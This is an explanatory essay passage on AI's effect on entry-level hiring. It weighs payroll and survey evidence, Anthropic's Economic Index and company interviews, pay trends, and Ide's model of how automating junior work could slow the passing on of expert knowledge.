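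Adjusting for education cuts the gap from 17.9 points to 9.1, but the data don't show which estimate is better. Language models are especially good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. If that is why graduate jobs declined, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect, and 17.9 is the better estimate. If they declined for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling, 9.1 is better.

Another possibility is that firms hired too many people during the pandemic and then corrected the mistake. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed ones. Relative employment has since fallen by 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, roughly by November 2022. A correction should have stopped there, but relative employment fell by another 17 points.

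The size of the decline is less certain than its direction. In a large Census Bureau survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was only 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024, which could be due to chance. In the ADP data, it was 13.2 points. The two sources are much closer for professional, information and financial services, where the gaps were 21.3 and 23.1 points. ADP's clients are also larger than the average firm, so some young people may have found work at small firms that the sample misses. For these reasons, the 19% figure isn't a reliable estimate for the whole economy.

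According to People Matters, an Anthropic study from March 2026 found that workers aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely than in 2022 to find a job in an occupation highly exposed to AI. Some may have chosen other careers or gone back to education.

AI probably explains more of the recent decline than of the early decline. SIEPR notes that when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls in response to critics, the decline became noticeable only in 2024. By then the models were much better and many more firms were using them, whereas in 2022 few employers could have replaced a junior employee with a language model.

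### Does it matter how people use AI?

If AI is one of the causes, employment should have fallen more where people use AI to do whole tasks than where they work on tasks with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test this with Anthropic's Economic Index, which works in three steps:

1. It matches conversations with Claude to tasks on an official list of what each occupation does.
2. It labels each conversation as automation or augmentation, according to how the user and Claude interact.
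3. It calculates how much of the use related to each task falls into each category. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then combine the tasks into a score for each occupation.

The mix of augmentation and automation depends on who is using Claude and how. In November 2025, 52% of conversations counted as augmentation, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that this was down from 57% in January 2025. Businesses delegate much more. Landymore's *Anthropic Report Finds Dire News About AI's Effects on Job Market* gives September 2025 figures of 77% automation and 12% augmentation for business use.

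In occupations where automation was one standard deviation higher, employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10 points lower, after allowing for augmentation and overall use. This link weakened with age and was close to zero for workers over 40. More augmentation had no clear link with employment growth among the young, but was associated with growth about 2.4 points higher among workers aged 41 to 49. Newer versions of the Index give similar results. Interest rates or remote work alone would not obviously produce this pattern, so it is some of the best evidence that AI is part of the cause.

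But the style of a conversation with AI is a poor guide to what happens to a job. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) describes a company that decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could query its database themselves with AI. If an executive refines a query with Claude over several rounds, the Index counts this as augmentation, which is correct for the executive even though the junior analyst has lost the work.

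The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, since the Index counts an engineer's single request to translate a manual as automation. The Index also records the topic of a conversation but not the user's occupation, so a shop owner's request for help with a contract adds to the figures for lawyers.

Companies often connect Claude to their own software, which sends a complete request and receives a complete answer with no person involved. This looks like automation even if an employee then spends an hour correcting the result.

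The labels may also partly measure how good the model is. If an accountant needs five rounds to get a usable report from one model but only one instruction with the next, the label changes from augmentation to automation, even though the accountant's job may not have changed. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, told Claims Journal (2025) that it was unclear whether automation had risen because models could do more or because people had become more willing to delegate.

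These errors don't explain why the link with automation is so much stronger for young workers, but they do mean that an occupation with a high augmentation score isn't necessarily safe. It would help to know who did the task before AI and what that person does now, but a chat record can't show either.

### Firms that adopt AI

Brookings describes a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger of 65 million workers at 280,000 firms. Firms that adopted generative AI sharply reduced junior hiring compared with firms that didn't, while their senior employment hardly changed.

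SIEPR, however, reports that employment at firms that bought AI services for business grew by 10% in the following two years, mainly at those that spent the most per employee. Both findings can be true, because a growing firm can hire more people overall but fewer beginners. Neither comparison was randomized, though. Firms that are already expanding have more money to spend on AI, so some of that 10% growth would have happened even if AI had no effect.

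The best-known study that finds no effect on jobs comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard linked data on workers' use of AI to their employers. According to SIEPR's summary, AI changed which tasks people did and how they spent their time, but had not yet affected their employment, hours or earnings.

The Danish findings seriously challenge the expectation that large gains in a trial will quickly show up in people's pay. They conflict less with the American results than they may seem to, because the payroll study also found little change for most workers. The workers who seem to have lost out are those whom firms never hired, and they are hard to detect in records of people who have jobs. Danish employers may also have responded differently from American ones.

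Most American employers report effects similar to those in the Danish data. In a Census Bureau survey that SIEPR cites, only 5% of firms said AI had affected employment, with as many gains as losses. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 80% of executives said AI had not yet changed their headcount or productivity.

### What 58 companies said

Anthropic's interviews for *Working with AI* give a very different impression, probably because they cover companies that already use AI heavily. Its researchers held 66 interviews at 58 American companies, including trucking firms, law firms and hedge funds. According to Neely, people at two-thirds of the companies said AI had reduced hiring. People at only two companies described someone losing a job because AI had eliminated the position.

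Most of the companies that cut back expected to grow without the extra staff they would once have needed. About a third of the reductions came from not replacing people who resigned. One company cut its planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90% after it set up an AI agent to check documents against its rules. Ten companies hired more people because of AI, mainly to introduce the tools.

These proportions don't apply to American business in general. Faisal (2026) explains in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers chose the companies for variety rather than to represent the economy. All of them were customers of the company that conducted the interviews. The interviews are more useful for showing how employment can fall without layoffs and finding effects that other data miss.

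Nine companies had cut back on outsourced software development, customer support or legal work, according to 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the interviews. Faisal reports that offshore contractors were particularly affected. American payroll records don't include a support agent in Manila, so they wouldn't change if an American company stopped needing that agent.

Some effects are also hidden from employers. One executive found that employees wouldn't disclose that AI saved them ten hours a week, because they wanted to spend that time walking their dogs. Only 7% of the uses with a clear benefit mainly helped employees, compared with 55% that raised the company's output and 19% that cut its costs. A firm can't cut hiring because of savings it doesn't know about, so employment may change more once managers find out.

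Anthropic's own workforce has shifted toward senior staff. Since early 2025, juniors have fallen from 27% to 9% of the company's technical hires and from 21% to 14% of its technical staff, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese summary of the company's October 2026 report. But the company also tripled in size in a year. If its technical staff had tripled while the junior share fell, the number of juniors would still have doubled, from 21 to 42 for every 100 people on the original technical staff.

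In April 2026, about a third of managers of machine-learning staff at Anthropic, and a fifth of those who managed software engineers, said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Wilmers and colleagues also found that hiring managers increasingly looked for autonomy and judgment rather than technical knowledge.

Outside researchers have questioned Anthropic's motives and the report's framing, according to Guardian reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the report came out, and evidence that its product does the work of many employees could appeal to investors. The company can also attract unusually experienced applicants, so other employers might not be able to copy its hiring.

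### Has pay for skill narrowed?

If AI lets weaker workers produce almost as much as stronger ones, employers may become less willing to pay extra for skill. Base pay shows little sign of this so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that pay trends hardly differed by age or exposure to AI.

Average pay can mislead when hiring falls, because the mix of workers changes. Suppose a firm has equal numbers of first-year workers on $60,000 and second-year workers on $70,000, for an average of $65,000. If it hires half as many first-year workers, the average rises to almost $67,000, although nobody has had a raise.

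To avoid this problem, the researchers also looked separately at new hires and at people who stayed with the same firm. Among those who stayed, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed occupations, whatever their age. Starting pay for young hires had no obvious relationship to exposure, while for older hires it rose modestly faster in exposed occupations. All these differences were small compared with the gap in employment.

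One reason may be that firms find it easier to stop hiring than to cut pay. Another may be that effects on different occupations cancel out. Under the expertise framework, an occupation's pay rises when it loses easy tasks and falls when it loses expert ones, so average pay could stay flat while pay in individual occupations changes a lot.

The records also leave out bonuses, commissions and company shares, which are a large part of pay in many exposed occupations and which firms often use to reward their best people. Base pay by age and occupation can't show whether a firm now pays its best salesperson twice as much as its weakest or only one and a half times as much. The Danish finding of no effect on earnings is reassuring about pay levels, but it also doesn't show whether skilled workers' pay advantage has changed.

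### Who will train the next experts?

Hiring fewer juniors saves money now, but it also leaves fewer people to become senior staff. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models what happens when machines take over the work beginners learn from. The model concerns *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that is hard to write down and that people learn by watching others succeed and fail.

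The model has two generations, novices and experts. Production requires expert knowledge and some routine work, which either novices or machines can do. Novices who do the routine work learn from the experts they meet. When they become experts, they use the best method they have seen or their own best idea, whichever is better. The economy grows because good methods spread and people improve on them.

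Machines reduce the cost of routine work, but they also mean that fewer novices meet experts. In Ide's model, firms automate more of this work than is good for society. To see why, suppose a machine does a year of routine work for $30,000, while a novice needs $40,000 to live on and would learn skills worth $25,000 to her later. Counting those skills, the novice costs $15,000, half as much as the machine. She would work for less than $30,000 if she could, but she has no savings, so the firm buys the machine. Neither she nor the firm counts the benefit to the people she might later have trained.

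Ide derives a formula for the loss. If *g* is the growth rate of output per person before automation, growth falls by this many percentage points a year:

100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a·x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

Here *a* is the share of entry-level tasks that firms automate, *x* is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge, and *θ* measures how much experts differ in skill. People spend *T* years as novices and then another *T* years as experts. Ide sets *g* at 2%, *x* at 65%, *θ* at 0.5 and *T* at 20.

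The loss is about 0.35 percentage points a year if firms automate 30% of entry-level tasks, and about 0.05 points if they automate 5%. In the 30% case, squaring 0.65 gives about 0.42, and 30% of that is about 0.127. Subtracting this from 1 leaves 0.873, and raising that to the power of 0.5/20 gives about 0.9966. This is 0.0034 less than 1, and multiplying that difference by 102 gives about 0.35.

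A difference of a third of a percentage point in annual growth compounds. Output per person doubles in about 35 years at 2% growth and about 42 years at 1.65%. In the scenario with 30% automation, the direct gains from AI make output about 7% higher after ten years than it would have been without automation, but after a century it is almost 20% lower.

Ide doesn't offer this as a forecast. The calculation leaves out new kinds of junior work and any help AI gives with innovation. It assumes that every entry-level task teaches something, though some are just tedious. It also assumes that experts will keep learning from other people what they could not learn from AI for a hundred years, and that may not hold for so long.

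Brookings makes a similar argument without the mathematics. It describes today's experts as a stock that firms are using up without replacing, so part of the present boom is borrowed from the future. A firm that stops training juniors can still recruit seniors from its rivals, but if every firm does this, there will be no seniors left to recruit. A single firm can't solve this by training more people, because its rivals can hire them away.

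The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that firms will need as many experts in 20 years as they do now. Suppose a firm has 100 senior staff, five retire each year, and half of its juniors eventually become senior. It needs to hire ten juniors a year. If it hires none for five years, it will later be 25 seniors short. That is a serious problem if the firm still needs 100, but not if AI has reduced the number to 75. The firm has to decide how many juniors to hire long before it knows how many seniors it will need.

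One possible hedge is to keep some junior positions and change the work. In Ide's model, tools that help novices do routine work better, without replacing them, raise output immediately and let them keep learning. AI that advises experts helps those who learned too little early in their careers, but novices who expect to have it later have less reason to learn now.

Because no firm gets the full benefit of the people it trains, Ide also suggests public measures, such as subsidies for mentoring or taxes on automating entry-level work. A tax would have to distinguish work that teaches something from work that doesn't, which would be difficult. Paying for training directly avoids that problem. Anthropic has set up an early-warning system and ways to move its own staff between roles, but acknowledges in its report that measures like these can't solve the wider shortage of entry-level jobs.

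According to 虎嗅网, some law firms now use AI to draft some of their documents, and junior and senior lawyers review the drafts together. If juniors in the patent trial learned little because they couldn't see what was wrong with AI drafts, a senior lawyer could have pointed out the errors. But the firm then pays two lawyers to read the same draft, which uses up some of the time AI saved.
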